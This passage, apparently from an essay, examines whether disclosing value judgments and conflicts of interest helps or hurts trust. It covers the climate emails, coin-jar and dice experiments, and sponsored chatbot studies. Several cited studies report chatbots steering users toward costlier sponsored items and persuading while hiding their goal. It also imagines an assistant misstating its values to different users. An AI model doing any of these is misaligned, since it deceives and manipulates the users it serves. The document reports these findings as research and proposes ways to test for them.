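John gives dogmatism as one example. People may think scientists should always be ready to change their minds, but a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until there is enough evidence to judge it. Disclosing value judgments can lower trust in the same way. If a toxicologist explains why missed harms worry them more than false alarms, someone who thinks good science is free of values will take it as a confession of bias.

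John accepts that openness might eventually give people a better understanding of science. But that could take decades, and in the meantime people who have lost trust may block action on climate change.

### Where the false picture comes from

In *Climate change denial and beliefs about science*, Kovaka (2019) examines Americans who consider themselves on the side of science and know that most climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, but reject that conclusion anyway. Depending on the poll, 32% to 52% of Americans reject it, although 79% say science has made life easier for most people.

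Ignorance of what climate scientists think can't explain all of this. 80% of people correctly said that climate scientists believe global warming will flood many coastal regions, and even conservative Republicans had a nearly 75% chance of getting it right. Many people overestimate how worried the scientists are. Only 31% knew that climate scientists don't expect warming to increase the risk of skin cancer.

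Kovaka suggests that these people have mistaken standards for good science. Decades of research have found that many high school and college students think that scientists should be free of values, that there is one step-by-step scientific method built on experiments, and that science progresses toward certainty. Like a lot of science that nobody objects to, climate science fails all three standards. It involves value judgments, relies heavily on computer models and remains open to revision.

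People who accept climate science have much the same misconceptions. They rarely look closely at how scientists work, so the misconceptions do no harm until someone presents a normal feature of science as a scandal. For example, a fellow at the Heartland Institute, which campaigns against mainstream climate science, listed six reasons to be a skeptic. The first two were that climate models fail to make accurate short-term predictions, which they aren't meant to make.

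Kovaka calls this case circumstantial. The surveys of students and the climate polls covered different people, so they can't show that correcting someone's ideas about science would change their mind about the climate. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, draws on data from the pandemic, when both trust and distrust in science increased, and similarly argues that misunderstandings of science leave room for political bias. If Kovaka and Hyde are right, openness will lower trust mainly among people who already dislike a conclusion, by giving them a respectable reason to reject it.

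Scientific institutions are partly to blame for the false picture of science as free of values. Branch (2022), in *Enhanced Epistemic Trust and The Value-Free Ideal as a Social Indicator*, describes how 19th-century scientists lectured directly to the public, while in the 20th century people increasingly learned about science from journalists and teachers, who concentrated on facts and left out the social and moral values involved in research. Branch argues that people therefore learned to treat freedom from values as a sign of whom to trust. Scientists who now hide their values to keep that trust would reinforce this habit.

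Figdor doubts that the false picture is the main reason trust is fragile. People who learn how a factory makes sausages will keep eating them if the alternative is hunger. Science likewise used to have little competition as a source of knowledge, but now people can easily turn to cable news, social media or websites that tell them what they want to hear. Figdor therefore adds a third assumption to John's two, which is that people should rank scientific institutions above their competitors. Openness is one way to earn that rank, because it treats people with respect.

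Figdor's main example is journalism, which never enjoyed the deference that science did. As competition grew, the *New York Times* began explaining why it withholds a source's name and how it verifies reports from the war in Ukraine. This shows that a newspaper under pressure chose openness, but not that openness made its readers trust it more. The disagreement matters because better lessons about how science works may not bring people back to science if they leave because they have alternatives.

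### The climate emails

John's main example began in 2009, when a hack made public thousands of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, shortly before a major climate summit. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes some of the worst. In one, Phil Jones, then director of the unit, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". In another, he promised to keep two papers out of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is".

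Many people took this as proof that scientists were hiding a fall in global temperatures. But the decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings. Some tree rings had stopped tracking temperature after about 1960, so Jones used thermometer readings for the later years of a graph. The "trick" was a technique for combining the two.

Eight investigations followed. Moore concludes that the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud, and *There Is a Cost to Being Honest About Science* (Hyde, 2025) reports that the inquiries found normal scientific practice. An independent review led by Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty. But the review called the graph misleading for not explaining the switch to thermometer readings, and criticized both the scientists and the university for not being open enough.

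The emails support that criticism. In one, Jones mentions that he has found a way around freedom of information requests. In another, he asks why anyone should share data with someone who wants to find something wrong with it. Even someone with a realistic view of science could object to this, because finding mistakes is one of the main reasons for sharing data.

People alarmed by the word "trick" in the emails had misunderstood a normal practice, as John's argument predicts, but those alarmed by the withheld data had a better reason to lose trust. Metzen notes that some scholars blame the damage on too little openness rather than too much, which seems right for the graph. If a note under the graph had explained the problem with the tree rings, the email would have revealed very little.

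It is hard to say how much trust was lost. Hyde describes alarm among some members of the public, and Metzen says media coverage influenced how people saw science, but neither gives a figure. Confidence in science as a whole doesn't seem to have collapsed, at least in the US. Kovaka cites a national survey published in 2013 in which about 88% of Americans had at least some confidence in the people running scientific institutions, about the same share as in the 1970s. Compared with a decade earlier, though, more conservatives had only "some" confidence rather than "a great deal". A loss of trust in climate scientists could also easily fail to show up in answers to a question about science in general.

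The case is also weak evidence about deliberate disclosure, because the emails were private messages released without context by people who wanted to embarrass the writers. A scientist who decides to state a value judgment can choose the words and explain why the judgment was necessary.

### Good news and bad news

Hyde argues in *Lying increases trust in science* that openness raises trust when it reveals good news and lowers it when it reveals bad news. For people who idealize scientists, bad news includes ordinary human imperfection. Similarly, when a US law made doctors' ties to drug companies public, people who thought doctors should never have such ties were disappointed and trusted them less.

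This fits the 2021 ratings of Dr. Spence, which seemed to rise a little with the health statement and fell with the growth statement. But in 2015 both statements lowered the ratings, and it isn't obvious why a commitment to public health would have been bad news then. The explanation becomes circular if researchers judge what counts as good news by whether trust rises. To avoid that, they would have to ask people beforehand what they expect of scientists, much as Zhang asked people whether *Nature* had endorsed a candidate before revealing that it had.

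Hyde points out that an institution that only wanted to be trusted would publish its good news, hide the rest, and invent some if it had none. Hyde rejects this "noble lie" because most people think it is wrong, because the truth usually comes out, and because people would go on expecting perfection. Hyde would rather teach people that scientists have biases and make mistakes but can still do good work. That is probably the best long-term answer, but it doesn't help an institution that needs people's trust this year.

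### Whether hiding values would work better

John thinks honesty should be the default but allows exceptions. Suppose a wolf is attacking the sheep, and the shepherd knows that the townsfolk will come only for a pack. The shepherd cries "a pack of wolves", and the townsfolk correctly believe that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. A climate forecast that sounds more precise than the evidence allows could work the same way. But John rules out "wishful speaking", in which scientists promote poorly supported claims to achieve some further goal.

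Figdor replies that both practices manipulate people's beliefs, so if one is disrespectful, the other is too. After all, the shepherd's real aim is to save the sheep, not to improve the townsfolk's knowledge of wolves.

Intemann's first reply is that people who withdraw trust because of a false belief about science are making an unjustified judgment, so openness has lowered their trust but not their *warranted* trust. That is correct, given what "warranted" means. Someone who trusted toxicologists only because they believed toxicologists have no values never had a good reason to trust them. But John is worried about the parent who stops listening to toxicologists and keeps using a dangerous bottle, and defining trust more carefully doesn't remove that worry.

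Intemann's second reply is stronger. Hiding values leaves the false belief in place, so people remain just as easy to alarm the next time they see how science works. People also often notice the values, especially those they don't share. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people could see that advice to isolate put public health ahead of their income, their children's education or their freedom. When officials presented this advice as pure science, these people had grounds to suspect a hidden agenda.

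Moore adds that well-leading works only if the audience doesn't know about it and already trusts the speaker, so it can't help experts who start out under suspicion, as climate scientists did. *Glass Hospitals* (Almassi, 2025) describes a test by the philosopher Annette Baier that helps explain what is wrong with well-leading. Under this test, a relationship of trust is corrupt to the extent that it depends on something that would destroy it if the trusting person found out. A scientist who relies on people's belief that science is value-free fails the test, while someone who keeps a surprise party secret passes, because the guest will be glad to learn of it later.

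John's argument also requires experts to judge what the public can handle, and they can be wrong about that too. Moore cites a survey published in 1961 in which 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, but they had no good evidence for this. Moore argues that experts often distrust the public as much as the public distrusts them. An economist who leaves out the drawbacks of free trade to avoid helping its opponents is making a similar guess about the audience.

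Other critics think the duty to be open matters more than the effect on trust. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, argues that experts in authority hold positions of public trust, which give them strong duties to be open and honest. Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, similarly treats openness primarily as something owed to the public rather than as a tool for winning its trust. On this view, an institution can't excuse secrecy by showing that secrecy keeps trust ratings high. But those who accept the duty still have to decide how to be open, and some ways do much more damage than others.

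### How each degree of openness can backfire

Openness can harm both the reputation of good experts and the quality of their work. Metzen separates these effects and finds that the risk of each depends on whether experts only make information available, explain it, or also answer to critics.

If experts only make information available, the main risk is to their reputation. As Schroeder warned, a bare statement of values often just gives readers a reason to distrust them. If a developer wrote only that "commercial and ethical considerations" shape its assistant's safety advice, a user could reasonably imagine something much worse than a 2% limit.

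A good explanation would prevent that misunderstanding, but having to explain everything creates another problem. Metzen draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that experts often have reasons that only other experts can understand. If they must justify themselves to outsiders, they may give the public reasons other than the ones they acted on. Or they may start to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow, which keeps their explanations true but makes their decisions worse.

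Nguyen's argument isn't specifically about values, but both of these things could happen with a safety threshold. Suppose toxicologists advise a developer to use different limits for rashes, infertility and cancer, and to adjust each for the quality of the studies. The developer might follow this advice but publish a simple 2% limit because nobody would read the full version. Or it might drop the advice and actually use 2% for everything because that is easier to defend. Its disclosure would then be accurate, but the assistant would warn too often about rashes and too rarely about cancer.

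Moore describes a similar argument by the economist Andrea Prat about investment managers. Clients can judge managers by their yearly returns or ask them to explain their strategy. Prat argues that asking for explanations leads to worse results, because managers then choose strategies that sound sensible to the client. This suggests judging experts by their results rather than asking them to explain their methods. Moore objects that this won't work for climate forecasts, because by the time the results are known, it is too late to act on them. The same is true of a chemical that might cause cancer in 20 years.

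Answering to critics can also be risky for experts, since not all critics want the truth. Metzen cites research on climate scientists whom powerful opponents intimidated with open letters and congressional hearings. Scientists who expect such treatment may avoid a topic or understate their findings. Scrutiny can also discourage people from thinking aloud. When experts and local people discuss health policy, participants may keep quiet if they fear that others will later hold them to a casual suggestion. A developer that invited complaints about its 2% limit might hear mostly from bottle manufacturers and relax the limit even if most users wanted a stricter one.

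But outside critics can also improve experts' work. Moore gives the example of AIDS activists who challenged how researchers ran clinical trials. They argued that some research practices served neither medical progress nor patients, without rejecting medical science itself. Prat's and John's arguments depend on the assumption that experts have already found the best answer, so outsiders can only interfere. This assumption is especially weak for value judgments, because toxicologists have no special expertise in how much risk a parent should accept.

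### Leaving the checking to others

Moore points out that ordinary people seldom examine raw scientific practice and judge it by themselves, although John assumes they do. Most rely on what Moore calls "trust proxies", such as journalists, campaigners, elected representatives or panels of randomly chosen citizens, who have more time to investigate. These proxies needn't be scientists, but they have to know enough to tell good conduct from bad. Members of Parliament who investigated the climate emails learned what the "trick" was, and anyone who trusted them could learn it from their report.

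Distrust can therefore be useful, because it leads people to demand scrutiny, and scrutiny can lead to safeguards that make experts behave better. Openness could then produce more trust that is deserved in the long run, even if trust falls at first. But this process can fail if the proxies people choose are misinformed or have something to gain from a scandal. Someone whose only source on the emails was a commentator hostile to climate science would have learned about the accusation but perhaps never about the inquiries.

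Almassi thinks experts should also do more of the interpreting themselves. A window into a hospital doesn't help visitors understand what they see, and different people need different things explained. Most parents gain nothing from hearing about Andrew Wakefield, whose retracted research linked vaccines to autism, and mentioning him might make his claims seem respectable. But a doctor can't remove the fears of a parent who believes Wakefield by refusing to discuss him.

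An assistant can adapt its explanations in this way far more easily than a doctor can. It could explain its 2% limit at length to a worried parent and mention it briefly to a hiker. The danger is that it could also change what it says its values are, telling the parent that it puts health first and the hiker that it puts convenience first while applying the same limit to both. Testers could check for this by posing as different users and comparing the values the assistant states with the answers it gives.

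### What users expect of an assistant

John's argument applies to AI only if users hold false beliefs about the assistant that openness would challenge. Many users no longer expect neutrality on politics. Democrats and Republicans in the Polarization Research Lab's study agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. A developer that admitted to such a slant would mostly confirm what people already thought. Zhang found that *Nature*'s endorsement lowered trust in the journal less among Trump supporters who had expected the endorsement, so such an admission might also lower trust in a developer relatively little.

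An answer about a plastic bottle is different because it doesn't look political. Users may assume that the assistant has looked up whether toxicologists found the bottle safe. If the assistant mentions that its developer set a limit of 2%, they could take this as evidence that the company tampers with the facts. Disclosure may therefore lower trust the most on questions where users would otherwise never suspect a value judgment, and where they stand to learn the most from being told.

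Intemann recommends correcting misconceptions about science at the moment they matter. An assistant could do this in one sentence, such as "No study can prove a product completely harmless, so anyone who calls one 'safe' has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and I use a limit of 2%." Users would have less reason to see the limit as a departure from proper science. The experiments on Spence didn't include an explanation like this, so it is unclear how much trust one would preserve.

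Secrecy would also be harder to maintain than it was for the climate scientists. Their emails came out only through a hack, but testers can find an assistant's limit just by questioning it. Suppose 100 people trust an assistant that deserves it. If it were open about the limit, 20 of them would stop trusting it. If it kept quiet, none would stop unless somebody exposed the limit, in which case 60 would. On average, secrecy preserves more trust only if the chance of exposure is below one in three (20 divided by 60). With a 10% chance of exposure each year, the total chance passes one in three in the fourth year. If testers are almost certain to find the limit within months, secrecy is the worse choice from the start.

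Testing can show what an assistant does, but not why its developer wanted it that way. The answers would be the same whether the company chose 2% because a stricter limit would have annoyed advertisers or because it had consulted toxicologists and parents. A developer could therefore disclose its thresholds, which outsiders can find anyway, and keep its motives secret until a leak or lawsuit reveals them.

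A developer also has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt. John's case for discretion assumes that the institution meets good standards, so that any trust it loses is trust it deserved. Climate scientists can point to decades of published research and to rival teams that were motivated to prove them wrong. A company that has just released an assistant has no comparable record for its value judgments, and secrecy would protect its reputation equally well whether the limit were 2% or 20%.

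## How disclosing a conflict of interest changes both adviser and advised

The experiments on Dr. Spence could measure only how readers react when a scientist discloses a priority, because Spence was fictional. Real advisers can also react to disclosure by changing their advice. Psychologists have studied both reactions in experiments on conflicts of interest, where a person's professional duty clashes with private gain. For example, a doctor may earn a fee for each patient who joins a drug trial. If the doctor has to disclose the fee, the patient can give the advice less weight, but the doctor may also recommend the trial more strongly to compensate.

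### The coin jars

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full results. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then estimated how much money it held. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator.

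An estimator earned $5 for an answer within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse answer, and nothing for one more than $5 off. Some advisers were on the same pay scale, and their estimators knew it. The other advisers earned more the further the estimator's answer was above the true value, up to $5.50. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimators were not told about the incentive. For the other half, the estimators saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. All advisers also wrote down a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they advised.

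The table shows averages over six jars, which really held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
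| Adviser's pay per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions by $3.32 over their private estimates when the conflict was not disclosed, and by $7.10 when the estimator knew about it.

Estimators did respond to the warning. Their answers averaged $3.35 below the suggestions without disclosure and $6.02 below with it. But that was only $2.67 more, and the advisers had added $4.00, so the answers went up by $1.33. If the advisers had left their suggestions at $20.16, taking off $6.02 would have given an average answer of $14.14, almost the same as the $14.21 from estimators whose advisers had no conflict. So the warning might have roughly cancelled out the conflict if only the estimators had reacted to it. (This assumes they would have taken as much off a less inflated suggestion, which they might not have.)

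The average answer with disclosure was almost exactly right, because students tended to underestimate the value of the jars and inflated advice pushed them toward the truth. But their answers seemed more scattered. If two students guess $12 and $24 for a jar worth $18, their average is exactly right, but each is $6 off. The increase in the size of the errors was statistically significant. The changes in pay narrowly missed significance, and the extra discounting could have been chance.

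Cain describes a second experiment, with 261 people, that fixed some of these problems. Estimators guessed the sale prices of Pittsburgh houses, which people judge more accurately than coins, and kept the same adviser for four rounds. Disclosure raised advisers' exaggeration from about $31,000 to $52,000 above their private estimates. Estimators' discount also rose, from about $11,000 to $26,000, and this time the increase was significant. The larger discount didn't offset the extra exaggeration, and estimators' pay fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. In a direct replication, disclosure again made advisers exaggerate more but had little or no effect on how estimators answered. With the two studies combined, disclosure still reduced estimators' pay.

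### Why advisers exaggerate more

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two explanations for why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice because they expect the other person to discount it. In moral licensing, advisers feel less guilty about biased advice because the other person "has been warned". Strategy alone can't fully explain the results, since a completely selfish adviser would have exaggerated as much as possible even without disclosure. Guilt is a plausible reason that advisers had held back.

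*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations. According to a summary by Loewenstein and colleagues, many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they feared that obvious exaggeration would backfire. The evidence for licensing was stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first, though people don't always act on their moral judgments.

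### Why recipients discount too little

People can't correct for a conflict of interest unless they know how much it changed the advice. Estimators who learned that their adviser wanted a high answer had no way to tell whether the suggestion was $1 or $10 too high. Cain adds that most people think of biased advice as deliberate lying, although much of it is unintentional. Someone who is sure their own doctor wouldn't lie may therefore see nothing to correct.

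A number that people have just seen pulls their own estimates toward it, even when they want to ignore it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States. The students first saw a suggested answer of either 422 million or 141 million, when the true figure was 281 million. Some of them also read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions had a large effect on the answers, but the warnings had no significant effect.

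Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had a second opinion from someone without a conflict. This seemed to work only if people got both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could easily see that the conflicted advice was biased.

### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they don't believe. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) showed members of the public in Pittsburgh the prize lists for two dice and had them choose one. Die A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. A stranger acting as adviser recommended a die and then watched them choose. In the groups with a conflict of interest, the adviser got a prize only if the chooser took die B.

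Most conflicted advisers recommended die B. Without disclosure, 53% of the choosers who got this bad advice followed it, compared with 81% when advisers had to disclose what they stood to gain. Yet the choosers who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less (2.86 against 3.35 on a five-point scale) and were less pleased with their choice. In a second experiment with more valuable prizes, disclosure raised compliance from 36% to 82%.

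Disclosing a conflict of interest can put pressure on people to follow the advice, which Sah and colleagues call the panhandler effect. Once both people know that the adviser will gain, "I get a prize if you choose B" sounds like a request, and it is awkward to refuse face to face. People may also worry that ignoring the advice will look like an accusation of dishonesty. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes how a man on a ferry offered passengers a choice of rewards for answering a survey, either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. The ticket was chosen by 8% of passengers when he gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it.

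The dice experiments also gave weak evidence of moral licensing. Advisers whose choosers took die B could privately roll either die for themselves. Of those who hadn't disclosed their conflict, 33% picked the better die, compared with 62% of those who had. Sah and colleagues suggest that the advisers who hadn't disclosed were trying to convince themselves that they hadn't misled anyone. The difference was smaller and not significant in the second experiment, and disclosure didn't significantly change what advisers recommended in either experiment.

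Several remedies reduced the pressure:

- **Disclosure by a third party.** When the instructions revealed the conflict instead of the adviser, compliance with bad advice was 52%, compared with 84%. In a further experiment it was 92% when the adviser disclosed, 72% when the instructions did and the adviser knew about it, and 47% when the adviser didn't know.
- **A chance to reconsider.** 88% of choosers followed bad advice in front of an adviser who had disclosed, but only 50% stuck with it after the adviser had left.
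- **A private decision.** When choosers decided alone from the start, 59% followed bad advice after a disclosure.

Letting choosers decide alone didn't solve the problem. Only 15% of them followed bad advice when they heard no disclosure, and more did when they heard one. Trust was about equally low whether the adviser or a third party disclosed the conflict, so a third party can give the same warning with less pressure.

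### When disclosure improves advice

Students who act as advisers in an hour-long experiment have no professional norms of their own to follow. In Sah (2019), *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, disclosure made ordinary participants give more biased financial advice but less biased medical advice. Sah argues that disclosure reminds people how advisers in that field should behave, and that people expect doctors to put patients first but financial advisers to look after themselves. Among financial and medical professionals, whose norms often put clients first, disclosure typically reduced bias.

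Advisers may also avoid a conflict so that they can say they have none. Sah notes that this works best when they know about the duty to disclose before they accept the money. Evidence from disclosure laws is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research on a Massachusetts law that reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drugs, but it reduced them for cheap generics as well as branded drugs. A federal law had little effect on the average payment from drug companies, and the paper reports that it led to larger payments to fewer doctors.

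In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) are skeptical of the more encouraging laboratory results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In practice, patients can rarely tell whether a fee changed their doctor's recommendation, and doctors often can't tell either.

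### When disclosure sounds like expertise

Surgeons sometimes tell patients that they are biased toward surgery. This bias comes from their training and outlook rather than company payments, so disclosing it is the closest case to disclosing a value judgment. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied men with early prostate cancer, for whom surgery and radiation have similar survival rates. According to Sah's review, 71% of patients whose surgeons disclosed this bias had surgery, compared with 26% of those whose surgeons did not.

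Surgeons may have disclosed more often to patients who were already suitable for surgery, so the researchers also ran a randomized experiment. About 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon, and 74% chose surgery if the surgeon mentioned his bias, compared with 65% if he didn't. The effect was much smaller, but disclosure still made the men more likely to choose surgery, when a warning should have made them less likely to. They also trusted the surgeon's expertise more when he disclosed, seemingly because they took the disclosure as a sign that he knew more about surgery.

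Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers were more persuaded by a blog post recommending a website for apartment hunters when the blogger said that the website had paid for the post. Fewer than half of them could recall the disclosure afterwards. Asking readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure weakened the effect, but the post was often still at least as persuasive as it was without one.

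Honest advisers can also lose trust they deserve. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments with 1,766 people in which the advice was good and participants had enough information to see that. Disclosing a conflict still made them think worse of the adviser's character. This effect was smaller if they learned that the conflict was outside the adviser's control, such as one created by an employer's pay system. If the advice went against the adviser's interest, disclosure also earned the adviser some trust. Spence likewise seemed to lose less trust when the conclusion went against the stated priority.

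### What patients and doctors do with the information

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) tested disclosure on real patients with several of the recommended safeguards. The Cleveland Clinic sent patients a letter before their appointments disclosing their doctor's financial ties to industry if these were worth $20,000 or more. A control group got an ordinary appointment letter. Sah reports that 57% of patients knew about the conflict afterwards, a good result for a single letter. But among some 1,900 patients, the letters made no significant difference to trust in the doctor or to missed appointments. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had changed their opinion of their doctor. Finding another doctor is a lot of trouble when you are ill, so patients have a reason to decide that theirs is fine.

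Two randomized trials found that disclosure had little effect on doctors, who should be better at using this kind of information. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. Learning that industry had funded it didn't change how credible or relevant they found the results, even though psychiatrists expressed critical attitudes to the industry. They read more critically when the drug appeared to work. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* also found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

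Editors also tell peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* surveyed reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which requires authors to disclose conflicts. But a survey can only record how reviewers think they use disclosures, and the Dutch psychiatrists show that attitudes can be a poor guide to behavior.

### Sponsored answers from chatbots

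Chatbots now have financial conflicts of interest. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google brought ads to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also cites tests in which the operator's instructions gently favored a sponsored flight at about twice the price, and most of the 23 leading models tested recommended it.

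Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people use either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to keep. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better than the rest on average. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they could identify the promoted books afterwards.

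| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranks sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. About the same share of people in every group turned down a $1 bonus to keep their book, so they weren't obviously unhappy with it. But after people learned how the experiment worked, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, including the group that had seen the labels. So people cared about something they hadn't learned from the labels.

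Based on these figures, a company might respond to a disclosure rule by letting its chatbot push sponsored products harder. A company that steers customers secretly has to hold back or they will notice. If the law makes it label those products, it no longer has a secret to protect. In this experiment, switching from hidden persuasion to open persuasion with labels would have raised sponsored choices from 40.7% to 55.5%. The coin-jar advisers also pushed harder when disclosure removed their reason for restraint.

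A more specific disclosure worked better in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Without disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew. But support rose by only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its goal.

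Unlike "Sponsored", these instructions revealed what the chatbot would try to do to people. The topics and tasks were also very different, so the wording may not fully explain why the results differed from those of the book experiment. People who saw the instructions argued back more, rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, not whether the arguments were sound, so some people may have resisted good evidence because they disliked how they got it.

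Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also gave the chatbot no information about who had seen a disclosure, so their experiment measured only how disclosure affected readers. A real campaign could adjust its chatbot in response. Since disclosure roughly halved the persuasive effect, the campaign would need a chatbot about twice as persuasive to restore it. That may be impossible if the chatbot already uses the best known method, but a campaign that had been using a less persuasive method could recover part of the loss.

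Users can also change what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short prompt "defeats sponsored recommendations" in twelve models. This avoids the discounting problem, because a user who can compare prices side by side doesn't have to guess how much the sponsor influenced the recommendation.

### Values instead of money

An assistant with no sponsor still has a threshold for calling a bottle safe, but users can't correct for that threshold as they would for a sponsor's influence. The estimators had a right answer to correct toward because each coin jar held a definite sum. With a developer's 2% limit, there is no neutral limit to correct toward, so users can correct only toward their own view. In one way this is easier, because users who know the assistant's risk estimate don't have to guess how biased anyone is. If the assistant says only that it "puts health first", users know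 the direction of its leaning but not the size, just as the estimators did with their advisers' bias.

Even a precise disclosure could anchor users. Many people have never thought about what chance of harm they would accept from a bottle. Someone who would have said 0.1% if asked beforehand may read "2%" and settle on 1%. An assistant could reduce this risk by asking for the user's limit before stating its own.

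A model may not feel any guilt that disclosure could relieve, but the people who build it do. A team that would hesitate to loosen the limit from 2% to 5% might find it easier if the documentation will mention the change and users can "decide for themselves". The model might also imitate human advisers because it learned from human writing. Researchers could test this by telling a model in half of its conversations that the user has read a disclosure, then checking whether it calls riskier products safe in those conversations than in the others.

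Social pressure should matter less with an AI assistant, because most people read its answers alone and can ignore the advice without depriving anyone of a bonus or hurting anyone's feelings. The effect seen with surgeons is a bigger worry. If an assistant says that it was "trained to be especially cautious about chemicals", users may conclude that it knows a lot about chemicals and follow its advice more closely, instead of asking, as they should, whether they want that much caution.

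The penalty for honest advisers is another reason for an assistant to explain that nobody can call a product safe without setting a limit. People were more forgiving when a conflict was outside the adviser's control, and this explanation makes the need for a limit look less like a flaw in one assistant. But the developer still chose the limit and shouldn't use the explanation to avoid responsibility for that choice.

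Perhaps the best effect of disclosing conflicts of interest is that an adviser may refuse a company's money rather than admit to taking it. An AI developer can turn down sponsors in the same way, but it can't avoid the value judgment of where to set a threshold. A duty to disclose that judgment can only push the developer toward a threshold it is willing to defend in public, which might be one that toxicologists and parents would support or just one that draws few complaints.

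## What AI developers publish about their value choices

The developer in the bottle example publishes one number, its 2% limit, but real developers publish long documents. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it many times since. Anthropic has a constitution for its assistant, Claude. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes it as an 84-page text, released on January 21, 2026, that addresses Claude first and human readers second.

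OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the meaning of "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", which a more intelligent model couldn't settle by itself. The most relevant of its several reasons for publishing the Model Spec is that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". If an OpenAI assistant calls a risky bottle safe, for example, a reader should be able to look up whether OpenAI intended that answer.

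Anthropic thinks openness about its intentions matters even when Claude falls short of them, and promises to report such failures, for example in its models' system cards. It also uses the document that sets out those intentions, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), to train Claude. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior" and that giving reasons for each intention makes Claude more likely to adopt good values. *Claude's Constitution* favors precision over accessibility because it is used in training. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the Model Spec mainly for people.

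The same text can't always both train a model well and describe it accurately to the public. Suppose a developer wants a limit of 2%, but finds that a model trained on "2%" ends up at 5%, while one trained on "1%" ends up at 2%. The developer would then need to write 1% in the training text but 2% in the public description. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but a developer that publishes its training text should check whether the text has this problem.

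The table sorts what OpenAI publishes by kind.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it tells someone asking about the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The assistant must not pursue an agenda of its own | It shouldn't be trying to talk them into a steel bottle |
| Framing rule | Each view gets attention according to its acceptance and evidence | Reassuring and worrying studies should both appear |
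| Threshold | The assistant expresses uncertainty when that would or should affect what the user does | They may get a caveat, but they can't tell at what level of risk |
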